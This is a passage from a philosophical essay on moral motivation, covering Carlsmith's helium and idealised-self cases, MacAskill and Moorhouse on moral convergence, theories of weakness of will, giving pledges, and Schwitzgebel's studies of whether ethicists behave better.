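The last part of the reply is that a *de dicto* concern for what is right is not fetishistic, since people can surely love their friends and also want to do right. Zhang (2021) disagrees, holding that someone moved even partly by a desire to do whatever is right is still a moral fetishist. Bosco (2025), by contrast, questions whether Smith's charge is decisive against externalism, as Smith takes it to be.

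Zhang's version is hard to accept in cases of moral uncertainty. Suppose a dying patient asks his doctor about his chances. She cares about honesty and about sparing him distress. Smith approves of both concerns, but here they conflict, and neither determines which she should follow. She thinks for longer, or asks a colleague, because she wants to get it right. An internalist could say that she is moved by her judgment that she ought to find out. But this judgment moves her to find out what is right, whatever that may be, so the internalist has brought back the motive that Smith objected to.

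People who change their minds about what is right can also act on their new view before they feel any concern for those it protects. A man who is persuaded by an argument that fish matter morally may stop eating them while feeling nothing for them. He may come to care about them directly later. In the meantime he seems conscientious, and it is unclear what a better person in his position would do differently.

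Smith's argument is most persuasive against somebody whose only basic moral motive is to do right. A society can act on surprising moral truths without such people, but it does need people who love particular things and would still revise their plans if they learned they had been wrong. Even if Zhang is right that this is a character flaw, it doesn't make the fish worse off.

### A proven duty to make helium

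The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a case in which the right answer is unconnected to anything people care about. Future philosophers prove that everyone ought, above all else, to maximise the amount of helium. This "ought" takes every kind of reason into account, so nobody who accepts the proof can claim to have better reasons to do something else. Everyone understands the proof, but no one feels any inclination to make helium. Carlsmith compares this to weakness of will in a whole species, or perhaps to sociopathy. He imagines morally sensitive aliens looking on, aghast that humans waste their opportunities on love and games.

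Some people might make helium anyway, simply because it was right. They might look for something to like about it, bring up their children to like it, or rewire their own brains. In Carlsmith's example, they already understand everything there is to understand and still don't care about helium, so their indifference doesn't come from failing to grasp some merit in it.

If moral realism and externalism are both true, someone could understand a duty and still not care about it. Carlsmith is more drawn to a version of realism in which anyone who fully understood why helium was good would come to want it. But he finds this view hard to make sense of, because it is unclear how learning a fact could change a person's motives regardless of what she cared about before.

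On the kind of antirealism he takes most seriously, what a person ought to do depends on what she would care about if she understood everything. People who would be indifferent to helium even if they understood everything therefore have no duty to make it. This avoids the problem, but it also implies that a machine that would want only paperclips, however much it understood, ought to make them even if it had to kill someone to do so.

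An externalist who accepted the proof could conclude that her motives were faulty and try to change them, which Carlsmith thinks is sensible. But she would try only if she already wanted to do what she ought, whatever that turned out to be. Without that desire, she would know that she was indifferent to what mattered, but she wouldn't care.

The case shows that some theories allow a complete gap between what people know they should do and what they want, but not that such a gap is likely. Carlsmith has trouble imagining what the proof would be, since almost any argument that helium was the highest good would presumably help people see something appealing about it.

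### Refusing to follow one's idealised self

Many antirealists want to allow that people can be wrong about what is valuable. A popular way to do this is to say that what is valuable for a person depends on what they would value if they had all the relevant information and had thought it through. In "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), Carlsmith argues that this idealised self has much less authority than it seems to.

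Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, full of light bouncing between tiny machines, and says that it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe warns him that this would be an appalling mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced Galaxy Joe. However, he can't tell whether that process would give him insight or turn him into an alien.

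It would help to know which process of idealisation is right. One candidate is giving a person full information. Carlsmith describes an altruist who learns that a certain novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, would turn him into an egoist. He regards the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but would regard it as a revelation afterwards. Full information includes the novel, but it doesn't settle whether to trust his verdict from before or after reading it. The order in which someone learns things could also affect the views they end up with.

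Each person's present preferences may not settle which process is right, because those preferences may conflict and people can doubt them as they can anything else they want. Letting the idealised self choose the process is circular. It is also too easy a test to pass, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith thinks that even if all reasonable ways of idealising a person led to the same values, that person could refuse to adopt them. A friend of his was distressed at the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self's values. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith still treats idealised selves as advisers whom he can consult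 but need not obey. If none of the plausible ones would want to torture cats, for example, that is a good reason to think that torturing cats would be a mistake.

A realist can resist this argument about authority. If there are moral facts and the idealised self knows them, rejecting its advice means rejecting the truth. The argument is more troubling for an antirealist, because it leaves someone who wants to do whatever is right unsure what she should follow.

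MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that many people won't follow their idealised selves, and cite Carlsmith's essay in support. They ask the reader to imagine buying a birthday present for a partner. You might strongly suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no justification for putting your partner's interests above anyone else's, and would spend the money differently. You would probably still buy the present. Other people might agree to reflect only within limits, for instance on the assumption that their religion is true. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must remain recognisably human in its values. Someone with this view might reject a future run by AI successors even if those successors had reflected deeply and did nothing that humans would find offensive.

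### The argument from realism and antirealism

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against expecting widespread, accurate and motivational convergence is that realism makes agreement easier and motivation harder, while antirealism does the reverse.

If moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably seem very weird to most people. If internalism is true, learning it would give them a motive to act against their own interests, so they might prefer not to learn it. If externalism is true, they might learn it and do nothing.

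Under antirealism, the gap between morality and motive is much smaller, but people start from different preferences and have different ideas about how to reflect on them. Given these differences, there is little reason to expect the precise agreement they would need if only a narrow range of futures is nearly as good as the best.

Moral realism would bring agreement only if people had some way of finding the moral truth. The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that the essay assumes people would find it by reflection, without saying so prominently or arguing for it. If people instead perceived moral truth through a moral sense, for example, better reasoning might not help much. This criticism is fair, and it makes agreement on the truth less certain even under realism.

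If moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks, they may not match what evolution and culture have led people to want. But that possibility doesn't make a large mismatch probable, and some moral realists would deny that there is one. Richard Boyd, for example, connects goodness closely with the things that satisfy human needs.

It is also hard to see how anyone would come to believe a truly alien moral view. Philosophers test moral theories against their intuitions, which reflect what humans care about, and Carlsmith thinks this gives them only a slim chance of discovering a duty to make helium. If so, people would fail to do their duty because they never learned of it, and their motives would hardly matter. The more serious danger for motivation comes from views that people can reach from familiar premises but don't like, such as that they owe as much to strangers as to their own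 families. AI might extend what people can discover, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to produce moral arguments that humans would never have thought of.

An alien truth might also motivate people once they encountered it. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the view that goodness is a quality of experiences that people perceive directly, so anyone who had the best experiences would tend to believe those experiences were good. They think this view has some merit but that nobody should be confident of it. They add that humans might be unable to have the best experiences, just as a bat could not find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat.

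People can avoid a belief because of what it would make them do only if they have some idea of what the belief is. People who dread a lecture on giving to charity know roughly what the lecturer will say, and experiments confirm that some people avoid this kind of information. But nobody could have foreseen the argument for helium, so nobody could have set out to avoid it. They could only have avoided moral inquiry in general, and then they would have missed any welcome conclusions too. AI systems could make avoidance easier by predicting, before a person hears an argument, that she won't like its conclusion.

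The beliefs that would do most to change behaviour are the ones that self-interested people have most reason to avoid. A belief that would move someone to give away £30 is hardly worth avoiding, but one that would move her to give away her house may well be. Avoiding such beliefs need not be irrational. Carlsmith's altruist has a good reason, given what he cares about now, not to read the novel, and an egoist has the same sort of reason not to read a book that would make him an altruist.

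Avoiding an unwelcome answer is harder for a society than for one person, because people hear things from friends, teachers and opponents whether they want to or not. But where power is concentrated, a society may avoid the answer just because a few rulers don't want to know it.

If externalism is true, people could learn what is right and not act on it, but externalism doesn't make this likely. Sympathy and the desire to do right could be strong enough to move most people. MacAskill and Moorhouse say at one point that the correct view is so alien that it is unlikely to motivate people even if they learn it. Later they make the weaker claim that nobody should be confident that people will act on correct moral beliefs. Their argument supports only the weaker claim.

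Antirealism does shrink the gap on its simplest version, where "better" just means "what I prefer". But on that version people plainly disagree, since each of them cares much more about whether he himself starves than about whether others do. To make agreement possible, MacAskill and Moorhouse turn to a version where the correct view is what a person's idealised self would prefer, and the gap opens up again. The present Joe cares almost as little about Galaxy Joe's lights and mirrors as he does about helium. He would care about them after he had changed, but he has to be willing to change first. So this part of their argument looks too optimistic about motivation. If so, convergence is even less likely.

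*Would antirealists disagree?* Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are best. Most people would also have to decide what makes a life go well, whether anything else has value, and how to trade one good against another. They would even have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give simple principles that conflict with intuition. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with different starting points would answer all these questions the same way. They compare relying on shared human preferences to hoping that two people will pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

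One reply is that everyone is drawn to some states of mind and repelled by others, which could give them a common target. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people value some unpleasant experiences, such as hard exercise and sad films. Some readers of the essay replied instead that, after reflection, they would expect to want other people to get what those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this, because reflection may change everyone enormously. They compare such readers to a six-year-old who is certain that he and a classmate will be best friends forever.

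They also model each person's views as a random walk across a flat surface from the same starting point. On average, the distance between two people grows with the square root of time and is always √2 times the distance either has moved from the start. With a hundred times as much reflection, they would be ten times as far apart. In the comments on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay, a reader called OscarD objected that nothing justified using two dimensions. Moorhouse agreed that the choice was arbitrary and added that people would diverge faster in more dimensions.

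The assumption that the walks are independent matters more. If good arguments pulled everyone towards the same point, the distance between people would eventually stop growing. The model illustrates what happens without that pull, but it can't show that the pull doesn't exist. The list of questions that antirealists would have to answer alike is much better evidence, and makes this the strongest step in the argument, at least for anyone who accepts that the target is narrow.

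### Changing by small steps

Someone who would reject an alien conclusion today might accept it after a long series of small changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a person's idealised self could persuade her quickly, even if it explained all its arguments. They compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People did eventually come to care about online privacy, but no one person had to change that much, because each generation grew up with concerns only a little different from its parents', and with motives to match.

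Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to defer to a version of oneself reached by small steps that each earlier self approves. This could solve much of the problem of motivation, since no one would ever have to act on a view that didn't motivate them. It does less to ensure accuracy, because many small steps can lead anywhere and may be driven by something unrelated to moral truth. For example, the Mormon Church regarded polygamy as a defining practice until the US government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Political pressure led their beliefs and motives to change together.

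OscarD suggested a more hopeful mechanism. Most people may do only what polite society requires, but a few actively try to find out what is good, and they could gradually influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better moral views also tend to be more persuasive, and that bad ideas might spread more easily even among people who reason very well. OscarD answered that this influence would still help if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated. It would fail if truer views tended to be less persuasive, which could happen if the moral truth were so complicated that simpler ideas always had the advantage. But perhaps those simpler ideas would be close to the truth.

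If many different futures are nearly as good as the best one, a society that slowly drifted towards roughly the right moral view would do well. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a single moral error can remove most of the future's value. If so, a simple and popular view that was nearly right might still lead people to lose almost all of that value.

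## Weakness of will

Anna, Ben and Carla live in the country of non-givers, and each spends the £3,000 they owe on a holiday. Anna agrees that she has a duty to give, but the thought doesn't move her at all. Ben agrees that morality requires him to give, but he weighs this against his own interests and concludes that he has better reason to take the holiday. Carla also weighs everything and concludes that giving the money would be best, but she books the holiday anyway.

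Carla is weak-willed, and she is the only one of the three who is irrational by her own standards. Ben may be selfish, or wrong about how much morality matters, but he does what he thinks he has most reason to do. Anna, an amoralist, doesn't contradict herself either, as long as she judges only that *morality* requires her to give.

They would need different remedies. A good argument might change Ben's mind. Carla already accepts the conclusion but might welcome something that made her act on it, while Anna has no use for either remedy.

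### Hare's denial that Carla exists

Some philosophers think nobody does what Carla seems to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) begins with Plato's Socrates, who claimed that people never stay on one course while believing that a better one is open to them. R. M. Hare reached much the same conclusion. He thought moral judgments guide conduct, so "I ought to give" has to answer the question "What shall I do?", and only a command to oneself, "Let me give", can do that. Sincerely accepting a command to oneself, in his view, means carrying it out if one can. So if Carla could have given and didn't, she never really judged that she ought to.

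Hare could explain Carla's behaviour in two ways. She may have been psychologically unable to give, as he thought Medea was helpless against her passions. Or, like his remorseless criminal, she may have meant only that other people would say she ought to give. Both things happen, but they don't cover every case. J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner where there was one for each guest. He didn't snatch or lose control of himself. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse", he wrote. Carla may spend a week comparing hotels, which suggests she isn't acting on an irresistible urge.

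Hare thought the only alternative to his view was to give moral judgments no special role in action. If they had none, ignoring one's judgment about what is best would be no stranger than noticing which stone is the roundest and picking up another. It is stranger, so a good account has to explain how Carla's choice is possible without making it seem ordinary.

### Davidson's puzzle and his solution

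Donald Davidson attempted this in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). On his definition, a person is weak-willed if she does something intentionally, believes she could do something else instead, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. He was certain that people do this. However, he also accepted two principles that seem to rule it out:

- If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either of them.
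- If someone judges that *a* would be better than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Carla judges that giving would be better, so by the second principle she wants the holiday less than she wants to give. By the first principle, she will then give if she intentionally does either, but she intentionally books the holiday.

Davidson's solution depends on the phrase "all things considered". At first, Carla judges that giving is better in light of how poor the recipients are, and that the holiday is better in light of how tired she is. Neither judgment commits her to a choice. Later she judges that giving is better in light of everything she knows. Davidson argues that this too is only a judgment about what a set of reasons supports, and that she must take a further step to conclude outright that giving is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to Hercule Poirot,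 who may see that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard and still not be ready to declare him guilty.

According to Davidson, weak-willed people never take that further step. His two principles apply only to outright judgments, so they are consistent with Carla booking the holiday. She doesn't contradict herself, but she breaks what he calls the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to go on holiday, since she will enjoy it, but by her own standards she has no reason to go on holiday *rather than* give.

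Most later philosophers think Davidson's account leaves out the hardest case. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam stopped at Poirot's stage, but nothing in the example suggests that he did.

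The obvious way out is to reject Davidson's second principle. Alfred Mele holds that the strength of a desire can differ from how good the person thinks its object is, and that rewards that seem close motivate people disproportionately. This makes Sam and Carla easy to understand, but perhaps too easy, because if a desire is far stronger than the person thinks it should be, it is harder to say that she acted freely and was not overpowered.

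Weakness of will also isn't always bad. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, a runaway slave, but he fails to do it, and Jim is better off as a result. Nomy Arpaly argues that such a person may even be acting rationally, because a judgment about what is best is just another belief and can fit badly with what else the person knows and feels. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Huck's reasoning is still faulty, however good the result, because he acts against his own conclusion.

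### Giving up a resolution too easily

Suppose that in January Carla resolves to give £3,000 to a charity in December, knowing that holiday advertisements will tempt her by then. In December they do, and she decides that she deserves a break and that the charity can wait a year. She is now doing what she thinks best, so she isn't weak-willed by Davidson's definition, though most people would say she is.

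Richard Holton's account of weakness of will fits this case. For Holton, a resolution is an intention that someone forms in order to hold out against desires she expects to have later. In his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those desires. If Carla loses her job in November and keeps the money for rent, she has revised her resolution reasonably. Holton doesn't think any purely factual test can separate reasonable from unreasonable revisions, because one has to ask whether she *should* have changed her plan.

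Holton originally claimed that this is what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. He and May withdrew that claim in *What in the world is weakness of will?* after running experiments on how people use the phrase. They tentatively suggest that the ordinary idea is a loose cluster, with several factors affecting whether people apply it.

The version in which Carla changes her mind may be the more dangerous one. Alison McIntyre argues that it is usually more rational to give in while admitting that one is doing wrong than to give in and invent a justification. Someone who admits it still has her moral belief and can act on it next year. If enough citizens talked themselves out of the belief, as Carla did in December, the country would lose its moral agreement rather than just fail to act on it.

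### Why a plan can look good until the day comes

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains these reversals by the way people discount delayed rewards. In the simplest version of his hyperbolic model, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone has to choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that arrives three days later.

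| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

Ten days ahead, she prefers the larger reward. Two days ahead, she is indifferent, and after that she prefers the smaller one. She has learned nothing new about either reward. The only change is that both are closer in time.

Her preference wouldn't reverse if each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same percentage. At 10% a day, the later reward would be worth about 73 when the smaller one became available, so she would choose to wait. Ten days earlier, both values would be lower by the same proportion, and she would make the same choice. Hyperbolic discounting produces reversals because an extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by a much larger proportion when the reward is close than when it is far away.

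A moral plan can fail in the same way. Carla starts to enjoy her holiday when she books it, while any satisfaction from having helped someone comes later. In January both are remote and she prefers to give, but in December she can book the holiday immediately and prefers that. The benefit to the poor affects her choice only to the extent that she cares about it, so the model describes a conflict between two of her own concerns and can't explain Anna, who has only one of them.

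The numbers illustrate a pattern and are not realistic estimates. With k at 1 per day, £100 next week would be worth £12.50 today, and few people are that impatient about money.

Ainslie thinks people can resist temptation by treating today's choice as a sign of what they will do in future. If Carla believes that skipping this year's gift means she will probably skip them all, she has much more to lose than £3,000 worth of good, which gives her a reason to make a personal rule and keep it. Holton thinks resolutions can withstand temptation because they combine the intention to act with a second intention not to let temptation shake the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily. If that is correct, people who know they are weak-willed would do better to rely on something outside their own minds.

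### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists have measured the gap between intention and behaviour, mostly in studies of health. In surveys, the correlation between what people intend and what they do is about 0.4 to 0.5. But the same habits might shape both, so better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change people's intentions and then measure their behaviour. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 of these experiments. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)* reports their result that a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. It also cites Sheeran's finding that about 47% of people who intend to do something fail to do it.

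More recent research found a similar result for exercise. *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, a meta-analysis of 109 samples with 47,548 people in total, found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. Differences in intention would then account for about 17% of the differences in behaviour. This result is also correlational, so it doesn't revise Webb and Sheeran's experimental result. Researchers still disagree about the value of studying intentions alone. When critics said that research on climate action must measure behaviour, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) agreed in *Reply to Dablander et al* that behaviour matters, but defended changing intentions as a valid goal too.

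The 47% includes people who forgot, fell ill or changed their minds for good reasons, so it doesn't measure weakness of will. The studies also start from people's intentions, so they miss anyone who judges an act best but never intends to do it. Still, they give reason to doubt that moral argument alone will change what people do, because even an argument that changes people's intentions would probably change their behaviour a good deal less.

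### Plans, bindings and pledges

One remedy is to make the intention more specific. Psychologists ask people to form "implementation intentions", which *Implementation Intention and Reminder Effects on Behavior Change* describes as if-then statements about when, where and how to act. Carla's general intention to be generous would become "If my salary has arrived, I will transfer £250 that evening." In the exercise meta-analysis, people who made action plans exercised more, with a correlation of 0.36 across 27 samples. But people who are keen to exercise probably also plan more, so the plans may explain only part of the correlation.

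She could also remove the later choice by setting up a standing order or asking her employer to deduct the money. In the hyperbolic model, she would gladly give up the option of taking the smaller reward when it is ten days away, but would refuse in the last two days, so she has to act before the temptation is close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that such arrangements, and outside support, may help people more than resisting temptation in the moment. The people who seem to have the most self-control may be those whose habits keep temptation from arising.

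A public pledge is a weaker kind of binding, since people can usually break it with no penalty except embarrassment. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, has unusually detailed records of pledgers' donations. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, reports that 59% of pledgers record donations in their first year and about 30% do so after five years. Most of the fall comes early. In Whitfield's fitted model, the share drops to about 44% after one year and 36% after two, then levels off at 28%. Those who keep recording donations give about as much as before, roughly $8,500 a year.

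Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, so some with no recorded donations may still be giving. In a first survey, 28 of the 48 respondents with no recorded donations said they had given to highly effective charities in 2023, but only about one in ten of those asked had replied. Giving What We Can then followed up with 50 people who hadn't replied, and all six who supplied a figure said they had given nothing to such charities. From this, Whitfield roughly estimates that only 40% of pledgers gave to highly effective charities that year. Six replies are a very small sample, and two more people said they had donated but gave no usable figure.

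Most people who answered the follow-up gave as their reason either that they had no income or that they intended to donate in future. Lacking an income is not weakness of will. Those who intend to donate later may be weak-willed or may have a sensible plan, and it is hard to tell which from a survey.

The completion rate also doesn't measure how much good a pledge does. Many pledgers would have given anyway, and Whitfield's best guess is that only a third of pledged donations happen because of Giving What We Can. But a pledge that 60% of people break in a given year could still be well worth having if the rest give much more than they otherwise would.

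### Very large decisions

Most of this evidence concerns small acts that people have to repeat, such as going for a run or making a monthly donation. Someone who controls billions can decide once and have others carry it out. In 2006 Warren Buffett announced that he would give away more than 99% of his fortune. According to WSOC-TV's *Warren Buffett's philanthropy set a new bar for the ultrawealthy*, he left the giving to his children and the Gates Foundation because he thought they would do it better. This also meant he didn't have to overcome temptation every month for twenty years. Lawyers and foundation staff don't feel the donor's temptations, and AI agents might not either, though any delegate may have other aims.

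So momentary temptation probably matters less for such decisions, and we can learn little about them from the 47% figure. Delay is a more serious problem. Suppose that signing an irrevocable gift causes a wealthy founder 10 units of trouble on the day she signs and brings her 600 units of satisfaction 30 days later. With k at 1 per day, signing today is worth 600/31 − 10, or about 9.4, and signing tomorrow is worth 600/32 − 5, or about 13.8. Both are better than never signing, but she prefers to wait until tomorrow, and tomorrow she will prefer to wait another day. She could put it off forever while sincerely intending to sign. If she foresaw this, she would sign now, since 9.4 is better than nothing. A deadline would have the same effect.

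Signers of the Giving Pledge, which Buffett founded with Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates in 2010, promise to give away at least half their wealth while alive or in their wills. In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) count 22 American signers who have died, of whom eight met the promise, though some estates are still unsettled. Among the living Americans who signed in 2010, they estimate that only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, has already given away half. The others still have time to keep their promise. Collins and colleagues are critics of billionaire philanthropy, and they compiled their figures from public sources because nobody at the Giving Pledge tracks who has given what.

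Waiting can also be reasonable. The combined wealth of the 32 original signers who are still billionaires has grown by 166% since 2010 after inflation, so a donor who waited could now give far more. But a donor can make this argument in every year that markets rise, which makes it an ideal excuse for someone who would rather not give at all. McIntyre's point about rationalising applies especially to billionaires, who can pay clever people to supply the reasons.

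Large promises are often easy to withdraw. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the seven cofounders of the AI company Anthropic hold about $99 billion in stock and have pledged 80% of it, but that the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to a company filing. Some signers of the Giving Pledge have backed away from their commitments. Shibu (2026), in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows*, recounts that the investor Peter Thiel told the *New York Times* he had urged about a dozen signers to withdraw. Brian Armstrong's letter disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024, and Larry Ellison said in 2025 that he was "amending" his commitment to fund his own research institute and for-profit ventures. An observer can't tell whether such people have given in to self-interest or have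 honestly come to think that companies do more good than charities.

For that reason, making every promise irrevocable would be a mistake. A donor who bound herself completely at thirty would be stuck with whatever she believed then, including her errors. Buffett never went back on giving the money away, but in 2026 he redirected what remained from the Gates Foundation to his children's foundations. The Standard's *How Warren Buffett made philanthropy the billionaire endgame* reports that he also brought the deadline forward, from ten years after his death to 31 December 2034. He died in December 2026.

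Someone who wants to do what is right, whatever it turns out to be, could copy this arrangement by giving up the money irrevocably while leaving its purpose open. This protects the gift from her later selfishness while letting her keep learning what is right. But it doesn't ensure that anyone will spend the money soon. The original signers of the Giving Pledge have put about 80% of their donations into private foundations, whose managers can keep deliberating about what would be best.

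## What people do about moral beliefs that cost them something

Professional ethicists think about what would be best more than almost anyone else. Many of them have concluded that people should eat less meat and give more money away, and acting on either conclusion means giving something up. If careful moral thinking leads people to make such sacrifices, ethicists should behave differently from other professors, and students should behave differently after an ethics class. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has spent years testing both predictions with colleagues.

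### Whether ethicists behave better

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed professors at universities in five US states. They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, a response rate of 58%. Respondents first rated various acts from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good), then reported their own behavior. The web version had no back button, so people who used it could not go back and change their ratings after seeing the questions about their own behavior.

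| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say giving 10% of one's income to charity is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Typical share of income given in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Say it is bad not to be a registered organ donor | 60% | 56% | 42% |
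| Are registered on their driving licence | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Say regularly giving blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, among those eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |

The ethicists had the strictest views on all four issues, but their conduct was much like everyone else's.

Only 9% of the ethicists said that the typical professor need not give anything to charity, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups of professors. Among those who thought professors should give, ethicists typically put the right share at 5.9% of income and the others at 4.8%. Yet ethicists reported giving almost exactly as much as professors outside philosophy, so the gap between what they gave and what they thought people should give was wider.

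For half of the surveys, the researchers promised to donate $10 to a charity of the respondent's choice in return for a reply. The promise made no difference among ethicists, who replied at a rate of 59% both with and without it. It seemed to affect only the other philosophers, 67% of whom replied with it and 59% without, although they had reported giving the least. That difference was barely distinguishable from chance, and $10 is a small sum by which to judge generosity.

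People's reports about themselves are also a poor guide to what they do. About half of the respondents claimed to answer every email they got from a student. The researchers tested this by sending professors up to three emails that looked as if students had written them. Of the 122 people who made this claim and received all three emails, only 31% answered them all. Some explained later that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised. Even so, people probably behaved somewhat worse than the table shows. The comparison between ethicists and other philosophers may still hold, since the ethicists' answers looked no more suspicious.

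Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined the survey with behavior they could check themselves, such as whether philosophers paid their conference fees, slammed doors during talks or left rubbish behind. Across 17 measures, weighted equally, ethicists broke the norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from academic libraries, though the people who took them may not have been ethicists. Ethicists were also no more consistent. The correlation between how strongly people endorsed a norm and how well they kept it was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

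Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, say that findings like these seem, at least at first sight, to challenge the idea that intellectual reasoning has substantial power over moral life. But in the survey, what ethicists believed about meat was related to what they ate. Among ethicists who thought eating mammals was bad, 27% had eaten one at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists. Outside philosophy, the figures were 23% and 51%.

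The share of people who disapproved of eating mammals was 41 percentage points higher among ethicists than among professors outside philosophy. If disapproval caused that entire gap of 25 to 28 points, the share who had eaten meat should have been about 10 or 11 points lower among ethicists. It was 8 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. The result is therefore about as consistent with these beliefs having a fair amount of influence as with their having none. The other philosophers complicate this picture, because they ate the least meat at that meal even though fewer of them than ethicists disapproved of it. Some people may also have stopped eating meat for other reasons and come to disapprove of it afterwards.

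The survey gives some evidence of moral hypocrisy, meaning the desire to seem moral, perhaps even to oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. Schwitzgebel and Rust looked for suspicious answers. For example, someone might claim to eat meat at no more than three meals a week but have eaten it the night before. Philosophers with at least two suspicious answers judged lying in surveys more harshly than other philosophers did. Any one of those answers could have been honest, since someone who rarely eats meat may happen to have eaten it the night before. But people who care about a norm may also find it harder to admit, or to remember, that they broke it. If so, a society's stated agreement about morality would be even weaker evidence of how its members behave.

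Ethicists hold stricter views than their colleagues, so they do not seem to have used their training mainly to excuse their own behavior. Some of them seem instead to have reached demanding conclusions and then lived much as they would have anyway. However, people who already had strict views may have been more likely to become ethicists, in which case their training may not have changed their views either.

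Two graduate students, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists had stricter views than other professors but did not behave better or more consistently, according to Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, which expresses doubt that such studies can answer the question. The one exception was that the German-speaking ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian. There was a weaker sign of the same difference in the American survey, where 27% of ethicists said they ate no meat from mammals, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 13% of other professors. Moral argument may be unusually influential on the issue of meat, which matters because the best experiments on changing people's beliefs are also about meat.

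### An hour on the ethics of meat

These professors chose to study ethics, so comparing them with their colleagues can't show how studying it affected them. A better test would be to change some people's moral beliefs and then observe their behavior. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, came close to this with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. In some discussion groups, students read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat and debated it for 50 minutes. In the others, they discussed an article by Peter Singer, one of the study's authors, which argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when that money could save the life of someone in poverty. The researchers then surveyed the students' opinions and obtained records of 13,642 purchases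 that 495 of them had made on campus with their student cards.

Singer and Bradford Cokelet expected students who discussed meat to buy much less of it. Their coauthor Schwitzgebel, after his work on ethicists, expected no detectable change, and he was wrong. In the meat groups, 43% of students agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out small snacks. The share of these purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups.

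The receipts show that most of the fall came from many students buying a little less meat, and that it lasted at least several weeks. Of the 133 students who made at least five of these larger purchases after the class, only one seemed to have become a vegetarian. By coincidence, the figures also match what would have happened if the class had convinced an extra 14% of students and all of them had stopped buying meat, since 14% of 52 is about 7.

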